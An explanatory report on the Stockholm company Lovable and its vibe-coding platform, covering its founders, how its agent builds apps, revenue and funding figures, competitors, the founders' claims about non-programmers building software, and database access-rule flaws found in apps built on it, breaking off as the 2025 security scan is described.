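# Lovable, its founders Anton Osika and Fabian Hedin, and Stockholm's vibe-coding boom

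## Who founded Lovable, and how does its product work?

Lovable is a Stockholm company whose product, of the same name, builds web applications from instructions in ordinary language. The user describes what the application should do, a language model writes the code, and Lovable puts the result on the web. Anton Osika and Fabian Hedin founded the company in 2023. Techkoll's *Svenska Lovable vill hjälpa användare att driva företag* (2026) reports Osika's count of more than 70 million projects by that November, which includes any software someone has started on Lovable, finished or not. Investors had valued the company at $13.3 billion that August. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026), Verna, the company's head of growth, put annual recurring revenue above $600 million.

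Lovable is a tool for vibe coding, which means making software by telling an AI model what one wants and accepting its code while reading little or none of it. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, a few months after Lovable's launch. Karpathy had in mind a programmer working casually on a weekend project. Lovable is aimed at "the 99 percent who can't code", in the founders' words (KTH, *Anton Osika & Fabian Hedin*, 2025), and most of those people could not check the code even if they wanted to.

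### The founders

Osika graduated in engineering physics from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, in 2015. According to Stanoev (2025), in *Lovable*, a company profile for Contrary Research, he then became the first technical hire at the investment firm Ampfield, and in 2017 the first hire and founding engineer at Sana, which makes AI software for workplace learning. Some biographies instead list him as a co-founder of Sana. Stanoev gives a specific date and job, and the confusion may have begun because start-ups commonly give early employees the title "founding engineer". In 2020, Osika joined Depict, which recommends products to shoppers in online stores, as co-founder and chief technology officer.

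Hedin, also a former KTH student, started earlier. According to the Stockholm chamber of commerce's biography, *Fabian Hedin*, Hedin was running a Minecraft server at the age of ten, and in high school founded a property-technology start-up that Hedin later sold. Hedin also worked on Stephen Hawking's computer, and specifically on its interface, according to Stanoev. The two accounts differ on a job with former SpaceX engineers, which involved smart pillows in one and wheelchair technology in the other. London Tech Week's *Fabian Hedin* adds that Hedin founded the companies Tentium and TenFAST and worked as an engineer at CurbFood. From February 2022 to January 2023 Hedin led front-end engineering at Depict, which is how the two founders came to work together.

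As Lovable's chief technology officer, Hedin is responsible for the systems around the language model. Anthropic's *How Lovable vibecodes production software at scale* (2026) announces a May 2026 talk in London about two of them: a layer that catches coding mistakes across all users' projects, and a set of tests that every new model must pass before Lovable releases it to users.

### GPT Engineer and the false starts

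Osika wrote GPT Engineer in his spare time while still at Depict, and put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the spring of 2023. It was an open-source command-line tool that passed a user's description of a program to a large language model, which returned clarifying questions. Once the user had answered them, the model generated a codebase (the set of files that make up a program), according to AI Engineer's *Lovable*. The tool seems to have caught people's attention because it produced whole programs rather than fragments for a programmer to paste in. Stanoev counts GPT Engineer among the fastest-growing projects on GitHub at the time, and by April 2025 some 54,000 users had starred it (GitHub's way of bookmarking).

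A command-line tool is not much use to people who have never used a command line. Later in 2023, Osika wrote a plan for Lovable. According to Techkoll's summary, people who cannot program should be able to create, publish and improve software by chatting, and see the result immediately. The first attempt was a browser version, the GPT Engineer App.

Stanoev's chronology of what came next seems inconsistent. Stanoev writes that the app launched in late 2023, reached the front pages of Product Hunt and Hacker News (two sites where technology enthusiasts share new things) and gained hundreds of paying users overnight, but later describes two failed launches under the same name in the spring and summer of 2024. A burst of interest that soon faded would fit both statements, but that is a guess. Stanoev says the launches failed because the team had not properly tested what users needed, the models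 were not ready, and the name led people to underestimate what the tool could do.

The first version was also too ambitious. Hedin told Crew, in *First Block with Fabian Hedin, Co-founder and CTO of Lovable*, that the team had built complex agent systems in anticipation of abilities that models did not yet have. An agent is a model that decides its own next step, such as opening a file or running a test. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence in advance and the model only fills in each stage. TWIML AI's *Vibe Coding's Uncanny Valley with Alexandre Pesant* (2025), an interview with Lovable's AI lead, traces the path from an elaborate agent that failed to a simpler workflow and then, as models improved, back towards agents. On 4 November 2026, Osika published *How we built Lovable, and why we keep rebuilding it* on Lovable's blog. One of its lessons, drawn from 100,000 pull requests (proposed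 changes to the company's code), is to match the agent's freedom to the model's ability. If that is right, much of the rebuilding was unavoidable, because every stronger model makes some of the old restraints unnecessary.

The third launch worked, after the team had renamed the product Lovable, listened to its target users, and connected it to Supabase, a hosted database service, so that apps could store data and log users in. Stanoev credits that connection with making Lovable usable for real projects, not just demonstrations. He dates the formal renaming to December 2024, but the company's first designer, writing in First Round Review's *How I Built a Brand with Heart at Lovable*, puts the launch in November and says the visual identity was prototyped in half an hour. November is the better date for the launch because the designer was there and Lovable celebrated its second anniversary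 in November 2026.

### One request, from prompt to published app

The owner of a hair salon, for example, could type a request for a booking app in which customers log in, pick a time and see their own appointments. The owner could also start from a template, a sketch or a screenshot of an existing site. In Lovable's Build mode, the agent carries out the request on its own. According to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, starting a message with "/goal" keeps the agent working until it reaches the goal.

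Lovable had no model of its own to run its agent in June 2025, as Stanoev pointed out, and its 2026 announcements still name other firms' models. The blog index that Lovable published in September lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as arriving on the 1st of that month and Opus 5.5 on the 22nd. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had gone through early testing in the spring. Lovable prefers to choose the model for its users rather than have them pick one from a menu, and an August post is titled *The model picker is a dead end*.

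Lovable built its own router to decide separately which company's servers should run the model. AI Engineer explains that spreading requests over several providers lets the agent switch when one fails or reaches its limit, but that staying with one provider saves time and computing. Successive requests about the salon app repeat much of the same text, and a provider that has already processed that text can reuse the work. The router therefore ranks the providers separately for every project, and each ranking holds for several minutes before the router draws up another. From recent successes and errors it also estimates how much traffic each provider can take, and it adjusts how often each one comes first in new rankings.

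With a model in place, the agent writes the front end, the part of the app that customers see. Lovable has long used React, a popular open-source library for web pages. Since 13 May 2026, new projects have also used TanStack Start, which assembles each page on a server before sending it, rather than in the visitor's browser as in earlier Lovable apps.

The salon app also has to store data. When a request calls for this or for a login, Lovable by default turns on a built-in backend without asking. The backend is built on Supabase's open-source software, according to Lovable's guide to it, though an owner can connect a separate Supabase account instead. The agent then creates the tables. Each project gets its own PostgreSQL database, according to Lovable's database documentation, and the agent records every change to the database's structure in a file. Unless the owner changes a setting, the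 agent will not delete or rename a column, since a published app might still depend on it. Instead, it adds a new column and copies the data over.

Meanwhile, the owner watches a live preview and corrects it by typing another message or clicking on the part that looks wrong. Since September 2026, a draft feature has let people try out changes without changing the published version. The separation is incomplete because every draft uses the project's one database.

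In *How Lovable self-improves every hour*, Lovable engineer Verbeek (2026) describes how the company uses corrections to improve its product. Explaining a mistake to an agent helps in that conversation, but the next user runs into the same mistake. Lovable therefore collects sessions in which the agent got stuck and recovered, and turns them into guidance for later sessions. The agent can also send complaints to its makers through a "vent tool", and they review the resulting fixes.

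Published apps run on Lovable's own hosting, at a Lovable address or a domain the owner has bought. In August 2026 the company moved its own website there too. According to its engineering post about the move (Lovable, 2026), the hosting serves tens of millions of apps, and the median app is small and gets little traffic. Owners can sync their code with GitHub and run it elsewhere, though they have to migrate data on the built-in backend separately. In October 2026 Lovable added tools that draw up a plan for finding customers, and Hedin told JDN (*L'objectif de Lovable est de devenir le cofondateur de votre start-up*, 2026) that the platform should become a proactive agent that helps with more than code.

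Lovable itself provides the agent and the guidance it runs on, the router, the preview, the hosting and the security checks. Anthropic, OpenAI and others supply the models that write the code, and the database, React and TanStack Start also come from outside the company. Stanoev saw a business risk in relying on suppliers, who could raise their prices or change their terms.

### Who can read the customer table?

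The salon's app now has a customer table with two rows, one for Amina and one for Björn. Each row holds a name, a phone number, an appointment and the ID of the account it belongs to.

When Amina opens the app, code in her browser can query the database directly, using a public key that the app sends to every visitor. The key (Supabase's older name for it is the "anon key") identifies the project and is unrelated to the public keys used in cryptography. Supabase's *Securing your data* says the key is safe to expose as long as row-level security (RLS) is on and its rules are correct. These rules are part of the database and decide which rows each person may read or change. If Amina has logged in, her browser also sends a signed token that names her account, and the database checks the rules against that token.

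Everything therefore hangs on the rules. Here is what comes back when a browser requests the whole table:

| Rule on the customer table | Visitor who has not logged in | Amina, logged in |
|---|---|---|
| None (RLS switched off) | Both rows | Both rows |
| Too loose: any logged-in user may read | Nothing | Both rows |
| Correct: users may read rows that carry their own ID | Nothing | Amina's row |

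With RLS off, anyone who visits can read Björn's phone number using only the public key. The salon owner may well not notice, because the page probably shows Amina only her own appointment. But that filter is part of the code in the browser and doesn't protect the data. Switching RLS on without writing any rules makes PostgreSQL return no rows to anybody, so the app looks broken.

The quick repair for an app that looks broken is to add a rule that lets people in, but it is easy to let in too many. *Your Supabase RLS Is Probably Wrong*, by the pseudonymous developer Not Elon, gives `auth.role() = 'authenticated'` as an example that AI models tend to write. This rule checks only that the person has logged in. It looks secure because it blocks visitors without an account, but if anyone may sign up, anyone can read the table. The correct rule, `auth.uid() = user_id`, compares the ID in the token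 with the ID in the row, so Amina and Björn each get only their own row. Changing a row needs a similar rule of its own, and if the salon's staff are to see every booking inside the app, they need another.

A salon that takes bookings without a login needs different access rules. Lovable's documentation describes a sensible default, in which the agent lets visitors submit a booking but not read, change or delete one. Anyone with editing rights to the project can read all the bookings.

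Lovable sets up basic access rules automatically, and the owner can inspect each one from the project's menu, as Lovable's *Avoiding security pitfalls* explains. The built-in scans also check these rules. Researchers have still found Lovable-built apps that exposed their users' data. Part of the difficulty is that a rule cannot be judged without knowing what the table is for. Letting every logged-in user read a table is fine if it lists opening hours, but the same rule would expose phone numbers if the table contained them.

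## How fast has Lovable grown, and what do its figures measure?

Lovable reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR) in July 2025, eight months after its launch, and $600 million by September 2026. Osika said at a conference in Helsinki in November 2025 that Lovable calculates ARR by multiplying the previous month's revenue by twelve, according to Nolan (2025), in *Lovable’s CEO targets enterprise customers*. An ARR of $600 million therefore means about $50 million in revenue in one month.

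The earliest figure in the table below is an estimate by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Sacra's *Lovable as Wix-style App Builder* gives both that figure and the one for June 2025. The rest are Lovable's own. Founded, a business site that shares an investor with Lovable, gives the dates of the milestones from July 2025 to February 2026. TechCrunch's *Lovable says it has hit $500M in annualized revenue* (2026) reports the next figure. Hedin gave the September figure on stage in Amsterdam, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Lovable says two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use it*. The last figure comes from Verna, Lovable's head of growth.

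| Date | ARR | Revenue in one month |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $7 million | $0.6 million |
| June 2025 | $84 million | $7 million |
| July 2025 | $100 million | $8.3 million |
| November 2025 | $200 million | $16.7 million |
| January 2026 | $300 million | $25 million |
| February 2026 (reported in March) | $400 million | $33.3 million |
| June 2026 | $500 million | $41.7 million |
| September 2026 | $600 million | $50 million |
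| November 2026 | over $600 million | over $50 million |

In percentage terms, growth was fastest in the first half of 2025, when ARR rose about twelvefold from a very small base. In dollars it was fastest early in 2026, when Lovable added $100 million of ARR in about a month. The next $100 million took roughly four months and the one after that about three. This is still very fast, but slower than Lovable had hoped. In August 2025 the company said it could reach $1 billion within twelve months. (TechCrunch prints the date as August 2024, which must be a slip, since the product had not yet launched.)

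### Reading the ARR figure

Journalists have often treated ARR as money received. Founded repeats a report that Lovable added $100 million in revenue in a single month, but it was ARR that rose by $100 million. Monthly revenue rose by about $8.3 million, from $25 million to $33.3 million. Min, in *Can Lovable, the Swedish vibe coding start-up, become Europe’s first trillion-dollar firm?*, credits the company with more than $100 million of revenue in its first year, although it had only reached that annual rate.

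The two measures differ widely for a company growing this quickly, because revenue was much lower in the earlier months of the year than in the latest one. Drawing straight lines between the milestones in the table gives revenue of roughly $400 million for the twelve months to September 2026, about two-thirds of the ARR at the end of that period.

It is also unclear how much of the revenue recurs. Lovable sells subscriptions, which start at $25 a month, but customers can also buy extra credits to build and run their apps. Someone who buys credits in a busy month may buy none in the next. If Lovable includes these purchases in ARR, as Osika's definition suggests, each one is counted twelve times. Colliander (2026), in *Svenska AI-raketen passerar 600 miljoner dollar*, instead describes ARR as a projection of current subscription revenue. The industry has no standard for which purchases ARR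 should include.

Outsiders cannot check the totals either. Colliander points out that the group does not publish its actual revenue, because its parent company does not file accounts in Sweden. The parent, Lovable Labs Incorporated, is a Delaware corporation, according to the encyclopedia article *Lovable (company)*.

The case of Rocket, an Indian competitor, suggests how much this can matter. Rocket reportedly showed investors an ARR of about $60 million while seeking a valuation of around $500 million. According to *Lovable-konkurrent lägger ned* (Colliander, 2026), a financial review reportedly put the figure in single-digit millions, and the funding talks collapsed. Rocket disputes this, saying that its chief executive's illness stopped the review before it was finished and that its bank receipts, books and reported revenue all matched. The company will close on 31 December 2026. None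 of this is evidence against Lovable. Its investors presumably examined its books before putting in hundreds of millions of dollars, but they have not published what they saw.

Dates matter for staff numbers too. Lovable had 120 employees at some point in 2025 and 146 in February 2026. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* (2026) pairs that February headcount with June's ARR, which makes the company look leaner than it probably was. In August, Lovable planned to increase its staff by 50 percent to 450 (Andersen, *Svenska Lovable rusar i värde*, 2026), so it must have had about 300 employees. ARR was then close to $600 million, or about $2 million per employee, down from $2.7 million in February.

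### Funding

Lovable's large funding rounds all came within thirteen months. Cooley's *Lovable Raises $330 Million Series B* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised on the deals, dates a small "pre-Series A" round to February 2025 and the Series A to July. Some accounts combine the two rounds and date the Series A to February. Sacra puts Lovable's total funding at about $950 million, which leaves only about $20 million for all rounds before the Series A.

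| Round | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, July 2025 | $200 million | $1.8 billion | Accel | 18 |
| Series B, December 2025 | $330 million | $6.6 billion | CapitalG, Menlo Ventures | about 30 |
| Series C, August 2026 | $400 million | $13.3 billion | Menlo Ventures, Scaleup Europe Fund | about 22 |

The valuation doubled between December and August, but Osika told Andersen's paper that ARR had nearly tripled over the same months. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of ARR than in December, as the last column shows. Growth had already slowed, and they may have expected it to slow further, though their reasons can't be determined from the ratio alone.

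The valuation also depends on the sale of a small stake. If the $13.3 billion includes the new money, the Series C investors bought about 3 percent of the company, and the price they agreed for that stake sets the value of the rest. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists Balderton Capital from Europe, Kaszek Ventures from Latin America and Tencent from China among the investors, along with earlier backers such as Accel and CapitalG.

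### Costs, customers and competitors

ARR measures what customers pay, not what it costs to serve them. Most software companies spend little to serve each additional user, but Lovable has to buy output from a language model each time its agent works on an app. Sacra puts the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 36 percent in May 2025, with a target of 65 percent for the second half of 2026. On $50 million in monthly revenue, a 36 percent margin would leave $18 million for salaries, marketing and everything else, while a 65 percent margin would leave $32.5 million. Sacra does not report whether Lovable has met the target, so the company could be making a comfortable profit or a considerable loss.

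Such margins can be unstable. Sacra's *Replit Margin Volatility from LLMs* reports that the gross margin of Replit, an American company and one of Lovable's closest competitors, moved between 36 percent and minus 14 percent during 2025, mainly because of what it paid for models. When customers use an agent more, both revenue and computing costs rise. In a month with a negative gross margin, Replit lost money on the service even before counting the salaries of staff who don't run it.

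Lovable intends to keep post-training open-source models, that is, training them further for its own purposes. This might lower the cost, but Sacra thinks Lovable still can't switch completely away from commercial suppliers because of the quality it needs.

The only accounts Lovable files in Sweden show only part of its spending. They cover its Swedish subsidiary, which had operating costs of SEK 161 million and an average of 42 employees in its first financial year, according to *Lovables lönelyft* (Stenlund, 2026). Staff accounted for SEK 137.6 million of those costs, so other companies in the group must pay most of the bills for AI models. The American parent provided the subsidiary with SEK 600 million in financing.

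The auditor remarked that the subsidiary had repeatedly paid withheld income tax and employer contributions late. Lovable attributed the delays to its finance department, which it was still building up. After earlier reports of unpaid Swedish VAT, Osika had said that the company would settle its taxes and any late fees. These administrative failures don't show that the revenue figures are wrong, but they suggest that the company's bookkeeping had not kept up with its sales.

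The number of customers who leave is even harder to establish. In November 2025 Lovable reported net dollar retention above 100 percent, but a company can reach that figure while losing many customers. The measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier, usually a year before. Suppose ten customers each pay $25 a month. A year later, four have left and the other six have moved to the $50 plan. The group now pays $300 a month instead of $250, so net dollar retention is 120 percent even though 40 percent of the customers have left.

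Heavy losses of this kind would not be surprising, since many people buy the product to build one thing. Bolt, another American competitor, shifted its focus to business teams after finding that its consumer users left quickly. Lovable has also been pursuing companies, which Colliander describes as an increasing source of its growth. In November 2025 Osika said that some employees who brought Lovable to work had helped it win contracts worth millions of dollars. Such contracts are probably harder to cancel than a personal subscription, but Lovable has not said how much of its revenue comes from them.

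Bort, who wrote TechCrunch's June report, thinks a low rate of abandoned projects would be the real sign that people are replacing bought software with their own. Lovable publishes the number of projects started and visits received, but neither number shows how many apps are still in use after a year. The Next Web also noted that nobody had independently audited the visit figures.

The companies that sell Lovable its models also compete with it for customers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code serve mainly programmers, but ChatGPT and Claude, which many people already use for other things, can now build websites and simple apps for anyone. Sacra expects these assistants to compete most directly for small projects, such as a landing page or a calculator. That could matter a good deal to Lovable, since the median app it hosts is small. Google supplies models to Lovable and sells its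 own vibe-coding tools, while CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns part of Lovable.

Hedin says Lovable delivers a finished product rather than code, because it also publishes, runs and scales the app. That distinguishes it from Codex and Claude Code, but less so from ChatGPT, which Sacra says can also publish sites and apps. For larger projects, the assistants would have to match Lovable's database, logins and permissions, and Lovable would have to stay easier to use by enough that people pay for a separate tool.

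### Is there a Stockholm boom?

Jacobs (2026) points out in *Lovable dubblar värderingen* that Lovable is worth more on paper than SKF, Skanska or Securitas, all long-established Swedish companies. Its valuation has also overtaken Replit's, which was $9 billion in the spring of 2026, and is close to that of the French model developer Mistral, which is about $14 billion.

Osika regards Europe as part of the explanation. He told Min that many people there care about what makes a product good, and that European culture encourages long-term thinking. In Helsinki, he said he had resisted persistent advice to set up in San Francisco, and argued that a company with a strong mission and a sense of urgency could find more available talent in Europe. By then, Lovable had persuaded several experienced managers, some from the San Francisco area, to move to Stockholm with their families.

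However, one company's success is weak evidence for a city's advantages, and Lovable was opening offices in San Francisco and Boston at the same time. Verna offers a different explanation, which would apply equally well in any other city. She says the AI market is expanding so fast that companies grow along with it, and methods that had never worked for her before have started to work at Lovable. She adds that a company still needs a product people love, since many others in the same market have failed.

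European policymakers want companies such as Lovable to stay in Europe. The Scaleup Europe Fund, a €5 billion EU investment vehicle managed by the Swedish investment firm EQT, co-led the Series C, and Lovable is among its first disclosed investments. Dina's (2026) *‘It’s still day zero’* reports that Victor Englesson, a partner at EQT, fears that European companies with mostly American backers will come under strong pressure to move their headquarters or list their shares in the United States. Lovable's parent is already a Delaware corporation, and American firms led or co-led all three of its large rounds, though the fund's investment gives European investors a larger say.

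Lovable's ties to Stockholm are nonetheless close. Its founders worked together at Depict, and Osika had earlier worked at Sana, so the company drew on experience from the city's previous generation of AI start-ups. EQT's growth fund had invested in the Series B before the EU vehicle invested, and the Stockholm payments company Klarna is a customer.

Lovable accounts for most of Stockholm's vibe-coding boom. None of the direct competitors that Sacra names is Swedish: they are Replit, Bolt and Base44, which the website builder Wix owns. Investors' enthusiasm seems to extend to other Swedish AI companies, though. In October 2026 Pär-Jörgen Pärson, a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone, warned of a sizeable correction in their valuations. Lovable would be vulnerable to one, because its valuation of 22 times ARR makes sense only if investors expect revenue to keep growing for years.

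## What do Osika and Hedin say about software written by AI?

Lovable's investors are betting that millions of people who cannot program will keep paying to make software. Osika and Hedin go further, saying that such people are often the right ones to make it, that companies can stop buying much of the software they use, and that Lovable should help run the businesses its users start.

### People close to the problem

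In September 2026, Osika argued at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, that people with expertise in a problem should build the software for it, "not people with certain types of certifications". Constantin reported in *We're way past vibes* (2026) that he meant people in marketing, finance or HR as well as engineers. The title is Osika's answer to critics who call such software a security risk.

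Lenny's Newsletter drew a similar lesson from an interview with Osika in March 2025, before the speech: finding someone who can build a product is becoming less of an obstacle than knowing what to build. That September he told Min that the 99 percent who don't code were "an infinitely large market". He talked mostly about how many of these people there were in 2025, but by 2026 he talked more about what they knew. Lovable's pursuit of large companies may partly explain the change, since an employer has more use for expertise than for a large market.

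Hedin gave an example at HumanX, a conference in Amsterdam, a week after Osika's speech. According to Constantin, Hedin described a sales leader at Uber Eats who knew every step of pitching to restaurants, and a tool built on Lovable that tailors the pitch to each one. A programmer would have had to learn those steps first. But knowing the problem doesn't help with everything. A hair salon owner knows better than any programmer how long a haircut takes, and may still miss a database rule that lets every customer read every phone number.

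Lovable's main evidence about who builds on its platform is *A first look at the build economy* (2026), a June report that combines usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 with a survey. In the survey, 80 percent of people building on the platform described their roles as non-technical. Nearly two-thirds came from outside the technology industry. More than 14,300 users answered in late May, according to Business Insider's *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026). With a random sample of that size, the 80 percent would be accurate to within one percentage point.

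The sample was probably far from random, though. Creative Collaboration's *$500M ARR, 146 staff, 80% non-technical builders* (2026), a repost of The Next Web's article, points out that a survey of a product's active users over-represents enthusiasts. People who had tried Lovable and given up were presumably less likely to answer.

A founder or designer who learned to program years ago can truthfully claim a non-technical role. Lovable's announcement to its user community, reproduced in CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable*, makes a stronger claim by changing "roles" to "backgrounds". If only 1 percent of people can code, as Lovable often says, a user base that is one-fifth technical has roughly twenty times the general population's share of technical people. Men make up 82.1 percent of users.

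Osika said at Dreamforce that 55 percent of customers and users had more than 11 years of work experience. Business Insider reported that just over 37 percent of respondents to the June survey had spent more than a decade in their field. Both figures could be right, since people change fields.

Other surveys have similar results, but they also come from companies that sell such tools. Retool, which makes software for building internal business tools, surveyed 1,128 of its users (McKeon, 2025, *The building revolution*). Retool's *2025 builder report* (2025) puts non-engineers at 65 percent, but that includes the 18 percent who described their job as "other", without whom the figure would be 47 percent. About 58 percent of respondents were senior staff or managers, which is consistent with Osika's description of experienced people solving problems they know.

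There seems to be demand among people who have never built anything. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, a survey of 1,000 American adults run with Lovable's competitor Base44, found that 59 percent had an idea for an app, tool or website, and that very few had made one. Having an idea is easy, however, so the survey may overstate demand. Bolt had also expected marketers and technical writers to adopt its product, but many of its early users were front-end developers who wanted to work faster, according to Sacra's *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*.

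### "The last piece of software"

Osika has used this phrase in two senses. In September 2025 he told Min that people will no longer have to write code once Lovable is complete. Three months later, when Lovable announced its Series B, he was talking about buying software. Nolan (2025), in *Lovable hits $6.6 billion valuation*, describes his vision of companies building their own tools for customer records, project tracking and inventory instead of buying a separate product for each. In July 2026 Hedin told JDN that a problem that once took twenty software subscriptions now takes one.

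According to summaries on Lovable's blog, the estate agency eXp Realty dropped contracts worth millions of dollars, a start-up replaced a $40,000 Salesforce contract, and Nursa, a healthcare staffing company, was set to retire more than ten contracts. But building a replacement does not always remove the old system. According to AI Engineer, the eXp Realty team built a service that combines data from more than 25 local customer-record systems. The service made those systems easier to use together but still depended on them for its data.

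Lovable's business decisions also suggest a more modest ambition than the phrase does. Its Series B investors included the investment arms of Salesforce, Atlassian and HubSpot, which all sell the kind of software Osika wants companies to build for themselves. By August 2026 Lovable had built nearly 100 connectors to other companies' products, and in September it announced that its apps would run inside Salesforce's. For now, Lovable seems more likely to replace small, specialised tools than the large systems where companies keep their records.

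By August 2026 Hedin was looking beyond apps. He told MacManus (2026), in *The Future of SaaS Is Apps That Agents Can Use*, that Lovable's users would increasingly build "capabilities", meaning functions that an AI agent can call without anyone opening the app. A customer could then ask an assistant to book a haircut, and the assistant would call the salon's booking function. This could weaken Lovable's claim to be the last piece of software, because the assistant people use may be ChatGPT or Claude, which belong to Lovable's suppliers.

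### The large customers

The biggest examples come from the founders, not the customers. Hedin said in Amsterdam that Deutsche Telekom had built more than 2,000 applications on Lovable and relied on them for important work. Osika said at Dreamforce that 300 McDonald's restaurants in the Nordic countries use a tool built on Lovable. Deutsche Telekom's total could include anything from 2,000 busy systems to a few busy ones and many experiments. The McDonald's figure is more informative in one respect, because it counts places where people use a tool.

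A senior director of product at Zendesk, a customer-service software company, told Nolan that teams there now get from an idea to a working prototype in three hours instead of six weeks. Osika said engineers at the consulting firm McKinsey built in a few hours what they had been waiting four to six months for an internal development team to deliver. Both cases are about speed, and neither involves people who know nothing about software. The same is true of the Nursa leader Osika praised at Dreamforce, apparently the company's vice-president of product, who built a new product in a weekend.

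Lovable also counts how many companies in the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have users on its platform. The figure was more than half in June 2026 and nearly two-thirds, or about 330 companies, by August. Hedin told JDN that the companies were among Lovable's customers, and said in Amsterdam that they "are using" it. According to MacManus, Lovable's August announcement said only that employees at those companies had used the platform, which would be true of a company where one person had tried it once.

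Hedin said that after employees start using Lovable at work on their own initiative, their employers come to Lovable with thousands of apps and ask what to do about them.

### A co-founder for people without one

In January 2026 Osika was presenting Lovable as a "technical co-founder", according to TBPN Digest's *Lovable hits $300M ARR* (2026). By July Hedin was describing a broader role, telling JDN that Lovable should become a start-up's co-founder. A technical co-founder builds the start-up's product, but a start-up also needs someone to find customers.

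Lovable's growth tools, released on 14 October 2026, are an attempt at this second job. According to Techkoll, the user sets a goal, such as the first hundred sign-ups, and Lovable draws up a plan based on the app, its audience and its traffic. The plan may include advertising on Google or Facebook, but for a new app it often starts with a clearer landing page or better search visibility. Lovable takes no action without the user's approval. Wired covered the change under the title *Lovable wants you to vibe code a living*.

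The tools respond to the difficulty of finding customers. Lovable surveyed just over 400 people who run businesses or side projects on the platform. A third did not know where to start looking for customers, and another third had tried only social media and their own contacts.

Hedin told JDN that 80 percent of users come to Lovable to build an app that will earn money, but 60.5 percent of respondents to the larger June survey were making no money from their projects yet. If he took his figure from the survey, it combines the 54.6 percent who were building a business with the 24.6 percent who had a side project they hoped to earn from. CommunityOne's copy of the announcement gives the share with revenue as 35 percent. That share may well rise, because Lovable had offered its own payments feature for only about three months at the time. Some users have earned five- or six-figure sums, but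 Lovable did not disclose how many.

A few successes would reveal little about the typical user. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* reports that the top tenth of solo founders in 2025 made 61 times as much revenue in their first six months as the median founder, up from 34 times four years earlier.

In *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) revisited three start-ups whose early revenue had been good publicity for Lovable. Quicktables, which had reported €90,000 in ARR after two months, was quietly sold. Lumoo had aimed for €1 million by the end of 2025 but stopped mentioning that target. Plinq had reported $450,000 in ARR after three months, but a later article gave its revenue as the equivalent of about $100,000 over six months, less than half that rate. Osika had personally invested in both Lumoo and Plinq.

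Three companies are a small sample, and silence about a target is weak evidence of failure. Plinq's founder had no technical background, and earning $100,000 in half a year is a respectable start. Brodzinski's objection to using ARR for a company only three months old is stronger.

### What do 70 million projects amount to?

In November 2026, Lovable reported 70 million projects and more than a billion monthly visits to the apps built on it. That averages about 14 visits per project per month, or one every other day. The earlier figures below come from Lovable's June report and, for August, from a partner at its investor Menlo Ventures, cited by MacManus.

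| Month in 2026 | Projects started | Monthly visits | Visits per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 50 million | 720 million | 14.4 |
| August | 60 million | 900 million | 15.0 |
| November | 70 million | 1 billion | 14.3 |

Traffic has therefore grown about as fast as the number of projects. The average doesn't show how evenly the visits are spread. If 1 percent of projects received 90 percent of the visits, those 700,000 projects would each have nearly 1,300 visits a month, enough for a small business, while the other 69 million would each have between one and two. The published totals are consistent with this split, but also with several million modestly busy apps. The number of projects mainly measures how often people start one.

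### Programmers, and the years after the first version

Osika told Min in 2025 that "much, much more people" would work as developers, because anyone could quickly become one. In the same interview he predicted that people would stop writing code. Both predictions can be true only if a developer is someone who decides what software should do and directs an AI to make it. Neither prediction covers what will happen to people who write code for a living today. Osika has also said, on a page published by Anthropic, that using Lovable is 20 times faster for developers than writing the code themselves. An employer could respond by ordering more software or by hiring fewer programmers.

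Hedin said in Amsterdam that changes which used to wait months for an engineer now take about ten minutes, and that Lovable works with companies' technology chiefs on who should build what. That leaves technical staff to set limits and check what others have made. At Lovable, engineers already delegate much of the coding. One of them, Alexander Lebedev, has described using swarms of agents to produce more than 150 pull requests a week. The company still needs engineers, and this autumn it announced a second engineering hub in London.

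Hedin says a first version takes a few hours or a day to build. A product that customers will pay for can take much longer. Fortune (2026) describes Dana Snyder, a consultant with no technical background, who spent six months building a platform for non-profit organisations with Replit. Snyder now manages most clients through it and is still the company's only full-time employee, so the effort seems to have been worthwhile.

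Critics worry mainly about what comes after that. Those Nolan cites doubt that people who couldn't have written the code will be able to maintain it, and The Next Web's article similarly argued that debugging and scaling software over several years has always required engineers. Even a ten-minute change can be risky. If the salon's owner asks for longer appointments, the agent has to find every part of the app that relies on the old length. If it misses one, two customers may turn up at the same time. A programmer would know to test for this, but the owner may not discover the error until customers complain.

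The founders' best answer is that agents can also do the maintenance. When Lovable moved its website to its own hosting, agents did most of the work on 850,000 lines of code, and the company reported one incident, which lasted 11 minutes. That is impressive, but experienced engineers were in charge. Lovable seems to recognise that its customers lack this advantage. In September 2026 it bought a company called Sutro to make software easier to understand for the people building it, and it publishes advice on how non-technical teams can hand a prototype over to engineers.

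Letting the person closest to a problem build the solution creates another risk for large companies, because that person may change jobs. In October 2026 Lovable warned customers about "undead apps", forgotten projects that are still online and connected to company data but no longer have an owner. It now offers administrators a way to clean them up automatically.

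## What security flaws have been found, and how did Lovable respond?

Most of the security flaws researchers have reported are in apps that Lovable's customers built, where missing or loose database rules let strangers read private data. Another flaw, made public in April 2026, was in Lovable's own platform and exposed what customers had typed to the agent. Lovable apologised for the platform flaw but has maintained that customers are responsible for protecting the data in their own apps.

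### The 2025 scan

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Lovable's competitor Replit, was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* describes how he changed a query that the page sent to its database to request the whole table of users. No row-level security (RLS) rules protected the table, and the query returned about 500 email addresses.

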